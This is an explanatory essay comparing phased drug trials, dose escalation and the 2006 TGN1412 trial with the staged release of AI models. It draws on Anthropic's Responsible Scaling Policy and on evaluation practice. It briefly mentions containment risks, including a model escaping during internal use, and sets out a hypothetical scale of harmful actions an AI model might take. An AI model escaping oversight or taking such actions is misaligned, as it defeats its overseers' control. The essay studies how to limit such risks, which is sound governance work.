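# Phased clinical trials and dose-escalation designs as models for releasing AI capability in stages

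## How drugs are tested in phases, and what is staged when AI is released

A clinical trial tests a drug or other treatment in people. Companies run trials of a new drug in phases, beginning with a few dozen participants and ending with thousands, and they need evidence from each phase to justify the next. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether human testing may begin and whether the drug may go on sale. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have proposed that AI should reach the public in similar stages, with time to look for harm before each one.

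### The phases

Drug testing begins with preclinical work, in which researchers test the compound on cells and then on several animal species, looking for toxic effects and signs that it might work. This stage takes about 31 months, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. Its application must contain the animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each study, and the agency has 30 days to review it, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. The agency can order a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, though it rarely does.

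Animal tests don't reliably predict what a drug will do in people. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review of six decades of drug failures, cites an estimate that they identify only 19% of serious adverse effects in humans. Some of the review's authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing, so the figure deserves some caution. But the 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412, in which the first doses given to people put six volunteers in intensive care, is reason enough not to rely on animal tests alone.

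Phase I is a drug's first use in people. Investigators study how the body absorbs and clears the drug, how much people can tolerate, and what side effects appear as the dose rises. The participants are often healthy volunteers, but investigators test cancer drugs in patients who have that type of cancer.

In Phase II, investigators give the drug to patients who have the disease and look for first signs of benefit and common short-term side effects. These studies are too small to establish that the drug helps.

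Phase III trials are large and typically compare patients taking the new drug with a control group taking a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug has to show a benefit. These trials also supply most of the safety data, because trials of a few hundred people can miss side effects that are uncommon or slow to appear. Before applying for approval, a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. Phase IV studies take place after approval, when the drug reaches a wider range of patients than the trials included.

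In the table below, the participant numbers for Phases I to III come from eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, the current US regulation. The Phase IV number and the typical lengths come from the FDA's guide. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated the pass rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug aimed at one disease.

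| Stage | Participants | Typical length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 80 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | None | | 91.8% |
| Phase IV | Several thousand | | |

Multiplying the four rates gives a programme entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. Of 1,000 such programmes, 473 pass Phase I, about 132 pass Phase II, 73 pass Phase III and 67 are approved.

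The success rate depends on how drugs are counted. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average of 14.3% across 18 large firms. They counted each active ingredient once and asked whether it ever won a first approval. A drug that fails against four diseases and succeeds against a fifth is one success by their method, but four failures and one success by Chancellor's. Still, Filipova and colleagues found that the failure rate has stayed between roughly 80% and 91% since the 1960s.

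A drug can fail in these figures without being dangerous. The share of programmes that passed Phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies enrolling more patients in Phase I and looking for early signs of benefit, so that they can drop weak drugs before paying for large trials. Companies also abandon drugs that they no longer expect to sell. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to biological causes, a category that includes drugs that did not work. The pass rates therefore reflect companies' judgement as well as drugs' safety. They are still a practical reason to test in steps, since more than nine in ten programmes that looked good enough to try in people did not end in an approved drug.

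Drug testing is slow. The table gives the FDA's typical ranges for trial length, and the averages in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* are 1.6 years for Phase I, 2.9 for Phase II and 3.8 for Phase III. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from first human dose to approval at 8 to 10 years. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer in 2025 and that the wait between one trial and the next grew by three months. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, points out that total development time now equals the longest of the past decade, while success rates across the industry have not changed.

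### Why exposure follows evidence

In its general guidance on clinical studies, the FDA asks for enough information before each study to show that the drug is acceptably safe for that study. Investigators can give a drug to 40 volunteers without proving it safe for millions, but they need better evidence before giving it to 3,000 patients.

Suppose a drug damages the liver of one in ten people who take it, and animal tests missed this. A Phase I trial with 40 participants would injure about four people. A company that went straight to a trial with 3,000 people taking the drug would injure about 300.

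Early studies also make later ones more informative. Investigators use Phase I results to choose the doses for Phase II, and Phase II results to choose the patients and measurements for Phase III. A company that skipped a phase would therefore expose more people to a worse-designed trial.

The number of phases matters less than the rule that exposure grows only as evidence does. The FDA calls the phase concept "a description and not a requirement" and allows phases to overlap or merge. This rule is worth borrowing from drug testing even without copying its four phases.

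Within Phase I, the dose also rises in stages. Investigators give a low dose to a cohort, a small group of participants who all receive the same dose, and study the results before choosing the dose for the next cohort. Before the trial starts, they define a dose-limiting toxicity, a harm serious enough to count against raising the dose, such as a specified degree of liver damage within 28 days. They also set the highest rate of such harm they will accept. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the rate stays at or below that limit.

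In an invented example, investigators test a cancer drug in cohorts of four and accept dose-limiting toxicity in at most 25% of patients. Patients with advanced cancer and few other options may reasonably run a risk of that size, but healthy volunteers should not. No patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at 10 mg or 20 mg. One in four does at 40 mg, and three in four do at 80 mg, so the investigators take 40 mg as the maximum tolerated dose.

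That estimate is rough. Even if the true rate at 40 mg were 50%, twice what the investigators meant to accept, a cohort of four would show one case or none about 31% of the time.

### Capability steps and access steps

An AI developer can stage both capability and access. A capability step is a move to a more capable model. An access step widens who may use a given model or what it may do, for instance when the developer first lets customers connect it to other software.

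The phrase "staged release" has been used for staging a model's capability and for staging access to it. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its own staff and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this as the standard case. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so each stage gave the public full access to a more capable model than the last.

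*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that usage of the term has since shifted. Most leading models now run on the developer's own servers, and staged release usually means opening one model to a few users first and to more users later. Here it is useful to define the term more strictly, as making an AI model available through a sequence of access steps, with time to observe between them.

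OpenAI followed this pattern in June 2026 when, at the US government's request, it offered a more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first to customers the government had approved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI expected the list of customers to grow the following week, and Tom's Guide's *Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch its next model* described a plan for wider release a few weeks after the preview. Under that plan, the number of users would grow while the model stayed the same.

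Widening access in steps limits harm in two ways, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). The developer has time to find faults while few people depend on the system, and it can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The second advantage disappears once outsiders have the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The developer has no way to recall those copies as a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

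Developers of medical AI already come close to the clinical sequence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) sets out a scheme in which they assess the general model first and then the product they have built on it. Before broad use, the product may go through "shadow" trials, running alongside normal care without influencing it, followed by pilots and staged rollouts.

Drug trials normally increase the dose and the number of patients separately, with different rules and evidence for each. In the invented trial above, the dose doubles from 20 mg to 40 mg while the cohort stays at four, and investigators decide whether to make that increase by counting dose-limiting toxicities. Phase II might then raise the number of patients from 16 to 200, but at 40 mg or less, and only under a new study plan based on the Phase I results.

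Unlike a drug trial, an AI launch can raise capability and access on the same day. A company with 100 million users can replace its model overnight with a more capable one that only its own staff and a few outside testers have tried. The medical equivalent would be to move every patient from 40 mg to 80 mg after a test on a handful of company employees. If something went wrong, investigators would struggle to tell whether the stronger model had caused it or the larger number of users had exposed an old fault.

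Frequent releases make it harder to separate the two. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI* (2026) cites one tracker's count, which put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026. Phase I of a drug trial alone takes several months. If a developer monitored each model through three or four access steps of a few weeks each, the next model would often be ready before the last step ended.

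*Staged release* replies that most releases advance the frontier only slightly, so there is little need to smooth the jumps further. This argument has some force, since a trial that went from 10 mg to 11 mg to 12 mg would hardly need a new cohort each time. But small increases add up, and a model can improve modestly on average while improving a great deal at one dangerous task. The argument holds only if someone measures how much each release improves the abilities that could do harm.

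### The origin of the comparison, and the question it raises

The comparison between drugs and software is older than today's language models. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, traces proposals for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that certain complex algorithms should not be sold until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use.

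Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell added the idea of stages in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). They thought the software that selects what people see on social media was changing users' tastes and pushing them towards extremes. Companies tested whether such software ran correctly but not how it affected people. The article proposed simulating the software's effects on society first, then testing it on a small group of users, and only then releasing it to the whole market. It did not specify how many users the small group should have, how long to watch them or what result should halt the release, all of which drug investigators write down before a trial begins.

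The methods used in drug trials carry over to AI only under certain assumptions. Starting with few people limits harm only if the harm falls on those people. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* stresses that drug testing is not designed for cases where someone uses the product against others, while a single user of an AI model may be able to injure many people who have never used it. Waiting between steps helps only if the harm appears during the wait. A limit on toxicity requires a harm that observers can recognise and count, and a gradual increase requires some measure of how much stronger one model is than another. Drug doses can be measured in milligrams, but AI capability has no agreed unit.

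## Defining the dose, the subject and the harm to be counted

Before a Phase I trial, investigators write a protocol, a binding plan that specifies the dose they will raise, who will receive it and which harms will count against raising it further. The dose and the patients are usually obvious in a drug trial, so most of the work goes into defining the harm, whereas an AI developer has to define all three.

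### Which harms count

A protocol defines a dose-limiting toxicity by its severity, timing and cause. Cancer investigators usually grade severity on the US National Cancer Institute's scale, which runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), with 3 meaning severe and 4 life-threatening. Many protocols count events of grade 3 or higher. The event must fall within an observation window, often the first 21 or 28 days of treatment, and the investigators must think that the drug may have caused it.

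Whether a harm counts as a dose-limiting toxicity depends on when it happens and what caused it. Severe vomiting that starts on day 10 would count, but if it started on day 40, investigators would only record it. A leg broken in a car crash on day 10 would not normally count either, unless the drug had made the patient dizzy at the wheel. Such questions are hard to settle fairly once a company is waiting to start the next cohort, so investigators fix the definition in advance, as *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* describes.

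A yes-or-no count loses information, since three patients with grade 2 events count the same as three with none. In *A Bayesian Adaptive Design in Cancer Phase I Trials Using Dose Combinations*, Diniz, Kim and Tighiouart (2020) proposed a design whose statistical model uses the grades themselves.

AI developers have mostly defined harm by its most extreme cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, defines such risk as harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. That definition covers severity and cause, but a developer can't use it to decide on the next access step, because waiting for such an event would reveal the danger far too late.

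A developer staging a release needs to track less serious events that happen often enough to count. On a hypothetical scale, grade 1 might be a forbidden action that a filter blocked, and grade 2 one that went through but that staff could undo. Grade 3 would be an action that caused an outsider to lose money or data, and grade 4 one that put lives at risk. The developer might count events of grade 3 and above within 30 days of each access step, and track the lower grades as warnings.

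Cause is harder to establish, because if someone plans an attack with a chatbot's help, investigators have to estimate what that person could have done without it. Anthropic's 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as the baseline and left out other companies' language models, because otherwise each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to its rivals'. For one of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this suits staged release better than a moving one, which would make each new model seem less harmful as the rest of the industry became more dangerous.

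### What the developer raises

A usable dose is something the developer can measure before each step, raise by a chosen amount and lower if something goes wrong. It should also track the risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure, and Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to treating it as a dose.

The company committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. A developer that triples its raw compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient raises effective compute ninefold, so it would have to stop and test partway through.

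Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should raise an alarm at 100. A model tested at 99 units would raise no alarm, and the next test would come at 396. Effective compute could still grow by about half before reaching 600, which would leave time to run the tests and react.

The scheme depended on knowing roughly where the 600 lay. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that current techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

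Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model needed full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, which is a little like recording the weeks since a patient's last visit instead of the milligrams taken. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the 2024 policy for promising only to check "routinely" whether a model had met either condition.

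The 2026 policy replaced the multiple with a judgement. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic still listed this version as current in December 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports rely largely on the company's own account. The old trigger was fairly precise but measured the wrong thing. A judgement can follow the risk more closely, but it makes it much harder for an auditor to say when Anthropic should have acted.

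Governments have also used compute, but as a single threshold instead of a series of steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that "reasoning" systems gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. Pretraining compute therefore no longer shows how much a system can do. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to how much two models differ in risk.

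Measured capability is closer to what matters. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It would count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and raise the alarm if it passed half the tasks. The rule is clear, but a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would still fail a given task about 35% of the time.

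Broader abilities are much harder to score. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concluded that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR is an outside evaluator and had access to private data for the review.

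*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that days later Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's research. But if a company can meet a threshold before any of its models does, the threshold is closer to a forecast than to a measure of dose.

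The number of users is easy to count and control. It is more like the number of patients in a trial than the strength of the drug, but it affects the chance of misuse. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack, a random group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while 10 million users would include about 100. But early users are rarely a random group. A preview for vetted companies may include no attackers, in which case its results provide little evidence about misuse by the public.

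Permissions and tools change what a given model can do to the world. They are attractive as a dose because a developer can grant them one at a time and take them back. Some are also easy to rank by risk. For example, permission to read and send email is riskier than permission only to read it. But there is no obvious way to rank permission to send email against permission to spend $500.

The time a model works unsupervised can be measured in standard units, and is probably the closest equivalent in AI to a drug dose in milligrams. A developer could let a model work for ten minutes between human checks, then an hour, then a day. The comparison holds only if the model, its tools and the number of copies stay the same, because an hour of work by 1,000 fast copies is a different exposure from an hour by one slow copy.

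A workable protocol would need more than one measure of dose. It would test each model for particular dangerous abilities and separately set limits on access by specifying the number of users, the permissions granted and the maximum time between checks.

### Three assumptions about risk

Dose escalation assumes that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. So if 20 mg is too toxic, investigators can rule out 40 mg without trying it. For AI, this assumption holds for some harms but not others. A more capable model may be more useful to someone building a weapon but give fewer patients wrong medical advice. A developer should therefore check the assumption separately for each harm it counts.

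Even where risk rises with capability, it may not rise smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The risk of a given model can also change over time, whereas the toxicity of a given drug dose stays about the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for looser safeguards on an existing model if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

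Investigators also assume that one participant's outcome does not affect another's. Vaccine trials are an exception, because vaccinating one person can protect others. AI users often affect one another. When one finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands can copy it the same day.

A large preview is less informative than it looks when its users' outcomes are linked. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each linked group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 1,000 users in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the preview provides about as much information as 92 independent users would.

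Links between users can also help, since one report may let the developer repair the fault for everyone, but the repair changes the product in the middle of the trial. Other developers can also affect the risk, unlike in a drug trial, where a rival's carelessness does not make the volunteers ill. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it made the rewrite because, if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace.

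Finally, investigators assume that harm falls only on the people who receive the dose. A trial with 40 volunteers can poison at most 40 people, but a preview with 40 users could harm many more if one of them can use the model to attack a hospital's computers. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* finds "little to no history" of drug development harming people other than customers, and a strong suspicion that AI could do so on a large scale. This slightly understates the harm from drugs, since antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect people who never took them. The contrast still holds for early trials, because so few people take the drug.

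Bystanders have not consented, and the developer may never hear from them. If it studies only users' complaints, it will miss most of the harm to bystanders. The protocol should therefore count them among those at risk and give them a way to report harm.

Some risks arise before a model has any users. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one, such as theft or the model escaping during internal use. Exposure to containment risks begins during training, and a small public preview does not limit them.

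### Capability and access as two drugs

Since a developer can raise both capability and access, the closest medical parallel is a trial of two drugs in combination. Separate trials of each drug may not be enough to show that the pair is safe, according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*. The doses that are safest and most effective in combination are seldom the best doses of each drug alone. Likewise, a model that is safe with few permissions may be dangerous when given permissions that were safe for a weaker model.

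This example uses three models of rising capability, numbered 1 to 3, and three levels of access. Level A is 100 vetted testers, B adds 10,000 customers, and C adds the general public. We assume that risk never falls when either capability or access rises. The table compares each combination of model and access level with 2B, the middle model at the middle level of access.

| | Access A | Access B | Access C |
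|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | No riskier | No riskier | Cannot rank |
| Model 2 | No riskier | 2B | At least as risky |
| Model 3 | Cannot rank | At least as risky | At least as risky |

The weakest model in public hands (1C) and the strongest model with vetted testers (3A) may each be more or less dangerous than 2B. The grid has 36 pairs of cells. The assumption ranks 27 and leaves nine open: 1B against 2A and 3A; 1C against 2A, 2B, 3A and 3B; 2B against 3A; and 2C against 3A and 3B. In each open pair, one cell has the stronger model and the other has the wider access.

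A developer that replaces model 1 with model 2 for all its public users moves from 1C to 2C, which increases the risk. Good results from model 2 with vetted testers (2A) do not show that this step is safe, because 2C is at least as risky as 2A.

*Continual Reassessment Method for Partial Ordering* (Wages, Conaway and O'Quigley, 2011) adapts the continual reassessment method to this problem. The original design updates an estimated curve of toxicity against dose after each result, but it needs the doses in order from least to most toxic. The 3-by-3 grid has 42 complete orders consistent with the 27 known rankings. Investigators choose a few plausible ones, fit a curve under each, and use the results to determine which order fits best. They then pick the combination whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

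*A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the formula for a Bayesian version:

π = q^exp(α)

Here π is the estimated probability of a dose-limiting toxicity for a combination, and q is the investigators' initial guess at that probability, based on the combination's place in the order. Updating the parameter α as results arrive raises or lowers the whole curve. Each candidate order has its own α and assigns the same set of guesses to the combinations in a different sequence.

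In an invented example, a developer can't tell whether cell 1B or cell 2A is riskier. It guesses a 20% rate of serious events for the safer cell and 30% for the riskier one. Six organisations then try each cell. Three have a serious event at 1B, and none do at 2A. With α held at zero, these results are about five times as likely if 1B is the riskier cell as if 2A is. If the developer first thought the two orders equally likely, it should now put the probability that 1B is riskier at about 83%.

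Partial-order designs are rare in practice. Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues (2022), in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method*, used one for a cancer trial that varied several drugs and their schedule, and found few earlier examples to follow. The designs become harder to use with each added dimension. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* describes a trial of three drugs with 12 combinations. If an AI developer separated capability, users, permissions and unsupervised time, with three levels of each, it would have 81 combinations and could not rank 62.5% of the pairs. A developer that never fits such a model can still apply the simplest lesson from these designs by raising one dimension at a time.

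### The other things an early trial has to find

Early trials explore more than dose. *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (Kimmelman, 2012) describes them as a search for an "intervention ensemble", a drug together with everything needed to make it work safely. Its dimensions include the schedule, how the drug is given, other treatments alongside it, the choice of patients, the monitoring and the outcome to measure. Investigators do not know all of these in advance. If a drug unexpectedly damages the heart, for instance, they may learn that it is safe only with heart monitoring.

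Given alone, the hepatitis C drug telaprevir reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, but in most of them the virus soon rebounded. When a small later trial added two standard drugs, the response lasted. Investigators who had varied only the dose of telaprevir would not have found this combination.

An AI model's ensemble includes its filters, its monitoring and the vetting of its users. A good result from a preview applies to the model and these safeguards together. If the developer later removes the vetting or loosens a filter, it has a new combination to test, even though the model has not changed.

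Kimmelman adds that early trials must also find where an ensemble stops working. Before approval, the makers of the drug cetuximab tested it only in colorectal cancer patients whose tumours carried a particular protein, because theory suggested that only they would respond. Doctors later found that patients without the protein responded too. The trials could not have shown this because they enrolled no such patients. Likewise, an AI developer that gives a powerful model only to vetted users will not learn whether the vetting prevents harm.

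Investigators in a Phase I trial have to cross the limits of the suitable dose range to find them, so some volunteers receive too little of the drug to help them and others receive too much. Kimmelman regards this as ethically difficult but often necessary. An AI developer has less justification for finding the upper limit on the public, because it can first remove safeguards and grant excessive permissions on an isolated network where the people and companies under attack are simulated. If the network is not actually isolated, however, the test will expose the bystanders it was meant to protect.

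## Choosing the first exposure: the TGN1412 trial

Investigators must choose a new drug's first human dose before they know how it affects people. They usually start from the highest dose that did animals no harm and give volunteers a small fraction of it. In the 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412, six men received 1/500 of a dose per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated, and all six needed intensive care. AI developers rely on a similar inference when they use a model's behaviour in tests to decide how much access to give it first.

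### The standard calculation

The calculation starts with the NOAEL, or no observed adverse effect level, which is the highest dose that caused no detected harm in animals. Investigators then convert it to a human-equivalent dose. They can't simply keep the same number of milligrams per kilogram, because small animals usually clear a drug faster for their weight. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* therefore recommends scaling most drugs by body surface area. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of such methods, gives the formula:

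human-equivalent dose = NOAEL × (Km of the animal ÷ Km of a human)

Km is body weight divided by body surface area, and the standard values are 12 for a monkey and 37 for an adult human. Investigators calculate a human equivalent dose from each species they tested and choose the one from the most relevant species. They then divide that dose by a safety factor, usually ten, in case people are more sensitive than the animals.

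TeGenero, the German company that developed TGN1412, had given monkeys up to 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks without seeing toxic effects. Multiplying 50 by 12/37 gives a human-equivalent dose of about 16 mg/kg, and dividing by ten gives a maximum starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose to start at 0.1 mg/kg, well below that limit.

Both safety margins quoted for the trial refer to the same starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, gives 500-fold, which is the monkey dose of 50 mg/kg divided by the human dose. Jennifer Sims, in slides published by the European Medicines Agency, gives 160-fold because she first converts the monkey dose to a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. Her figure is the one to compare with the usual safety factor of ten, and it still looks generous.

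### The trial of 13 March 2006

TeGenero hoped TGN1412 would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The drug attaches to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells. T cells normally also need a signal from another receptor to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. The company expected the drug to cause mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, to multiply.

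Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, carried out the study in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. It planned to enrol 32 volunteers in groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. The first eight were healthy men.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs the timetable. Staff gave the first man the drug at 8:00 and started another infusion every ten minutes. The sixth man to receive the drug was infused at 9:00, and the two placebo infusions began at 8:10 and 9:10. Each infusion lasted only three to six minutes.

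*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the men, describes their reactions. Five of the six developed severe headaches, typically about an hour after the infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Vomiting, diarrhoea and fever followed. The men were having a cytokine storm, a runaway release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-α, rose more than 600-fold in the first hour.

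After about four hours, the men's blood pressure fell. After about five and a half hours, staff first gave them steroids, which suppress the immune system. Under the protocol, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, so the staff did not have those results while the men were getting worse.

Twelve hours after his infusion, one man could not get enough oxygen and went onto a ventilator. About four hours later, doctors moved the other five to intensive care, fearing the same would happen to them. All six needed dialysis. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care and all survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to *TGN1412 10 years on*, an account by NIBSC, the UK's national laboratory for biological medicines. In the following weeks, five of the men had trouble concentrating and finding words.

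A ten-minute gap was too short to reveal any of this. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. Even if the first man had this headache, staff had by then treated three others and were starting on a fourth. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already ill when the last received the drug. The published times barely allow this, since the two doses were 60 minutes apart.

Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five. All six men had symptoms within that time, and the staff could have noticed them without a laboratory result. The staff would still have had to treat a headache and back pain as reasons to stop, which would have been easier if the protocol had listed these symptoms as possible early signs of a cytokine storm.

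### Why the earlier tests missed the reaction

Contamination was an obvious possible cause. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator that had approved the trial, sent the remaining drug to NIBSC. Scientists there found it identical to the material used in the earlier safety tests. They then added it to human blood cells, expecting to reproduce the reaction, but the cells did not react.

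The scientists had repeated a test that could not show the problem because they added the drug in solution. It produced a huge response only when they dried it onto a plastic plate with a hair dryer, stimulating the cells more strongly than the most potent chemical the laboratory used for comparison. This is probably because antibodies fixed to a surface can pull many receptors together more effectively than antibodies floating in liquid. In the body, other cells may hold the antibody in place by its tail. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, argues that researchers underestimated the tail's part in the reaction.

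Researchers later found a way to reproduce the reaction with the dissolved drug. In the RESTORE assay, discussed in *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, they first keep human blood cells crowded together for two days. This makes the T cells behave more like those in body tissue, which are in constant contact with other cells. Like the failed test, both assays used human cells, but they put the drug or the cells in a more realistic state.

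TeGenero had tested TGN1412 in monkeys because their CD28 closely resembled the human version. After the trial, some scientists suspected that small differences in the receptor had made the drug bind less strongly in monkeys. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* tested this by sequencing the CD28 gene in 25 monkeys. The part of the receptor outside the cell, where the drug attaches, was identical to the human one. TGN1412 bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not produce the burst of calcium that signals activation.

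Two years later, Eastwood and colleagues (2010) offered a probable explanation in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*. They compared individual types of T cell across species. Human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before, carry CD28, but one major group of these cells lacks it in the species used for safety testing. In those animals, the drug therefore had nothing to attach to on the type of cell that probably caused the cytokine storm in humans.

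TeGenero had checked that its drug would bind to the right receptor in monkeys, but not that the receptor was on the same cells as in people. The Royal Statistical Society's working party thought the problem might have started even earlier. Most human T cells carry CD28, so it would be surprising if the drug acted mainly on regulatory T cells. The evidence that it did came from rodents, and the working party thought TeGenero had not explored it adequately.

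The animal tests contained a faint warning. Attarwala notes that some cytokines rose moderately in treated monkeys, although the animals did not fall ill. Adapting a lesson from other researchers, he writes that even a minor effect in animals should prompt caution before a human trial. The warning is easier to recognize in hindsight, because a drug designed to stimulate the immune system should be expected to raise some cytokines.

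### The defence of the protocol and its critics

The MHRA reported in April 2006 that Parexel had followed the approved protocol and given the correct dose of an uncontaminated drug. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, published in the BMJ, noted that the report did not address whether treating one volunteer at a time would have been wiser. The MHRA had itself approved the protocol, and Parexel's compliance did not show that the protocol was safe. *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy*, an editorial in the same journal, says that the BMJ and others had called for an inquiry independent of the MHRA.

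The Royal Statistical Society's report shows that the reviewers left much unquestioned. The MHRA's medical assessor did not query the use of healthy volunteers, the gap between infusions or the delay in immune test results. The ethics committee asked how the company had calculated the volunteers' payment and whether it would screen them for tuberculosis. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion. A reply on TeGenero's notepaper described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but did not rule it out. Even so, the committee did not question a plan to dose eight men within two hours.

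The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, which published its final report in December 2006. According to O'Donnell's *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform* (2007), the group found that the tests on TGN1412 met the regulations but "did not predict a safe dose". The group had already concluded in its interim report that the drug caused the cytokine storm by acting on its intended target. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* adds that the group saw an "inherent hazard" in drugs that work only in one species, because their effects will be weaker in other animals.

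The Duff group made 22 recommendations, including that investigators give the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and wait before treating anyone else. The group also suggested that for some drugs that affect the immune system, patients might be better first participants than healthy volunteers, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. European guidance later adopted the wait between participants.

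The statisticians wanted investigators to justify the starting dose with numbers in the protocol, state how uncertain it was, and estimate how many adverse reactions each dose would cause. The protocol should also justify the interval between participants and give the waiting time for any laboratory result that would affect safety. Meeting these last two requirements in the TGN1412 trial would have shown that staff were due to give the final dose about seven hours before the laboratory analysed the first man's eight-hour blood sample.

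The working party also recommended that investigators who foresee even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm run the trial only in a hospital with full intensive care. The Northwick Park unit was on hospital premises, which may have saved lives but did not make up for the way the dose had been chosen.

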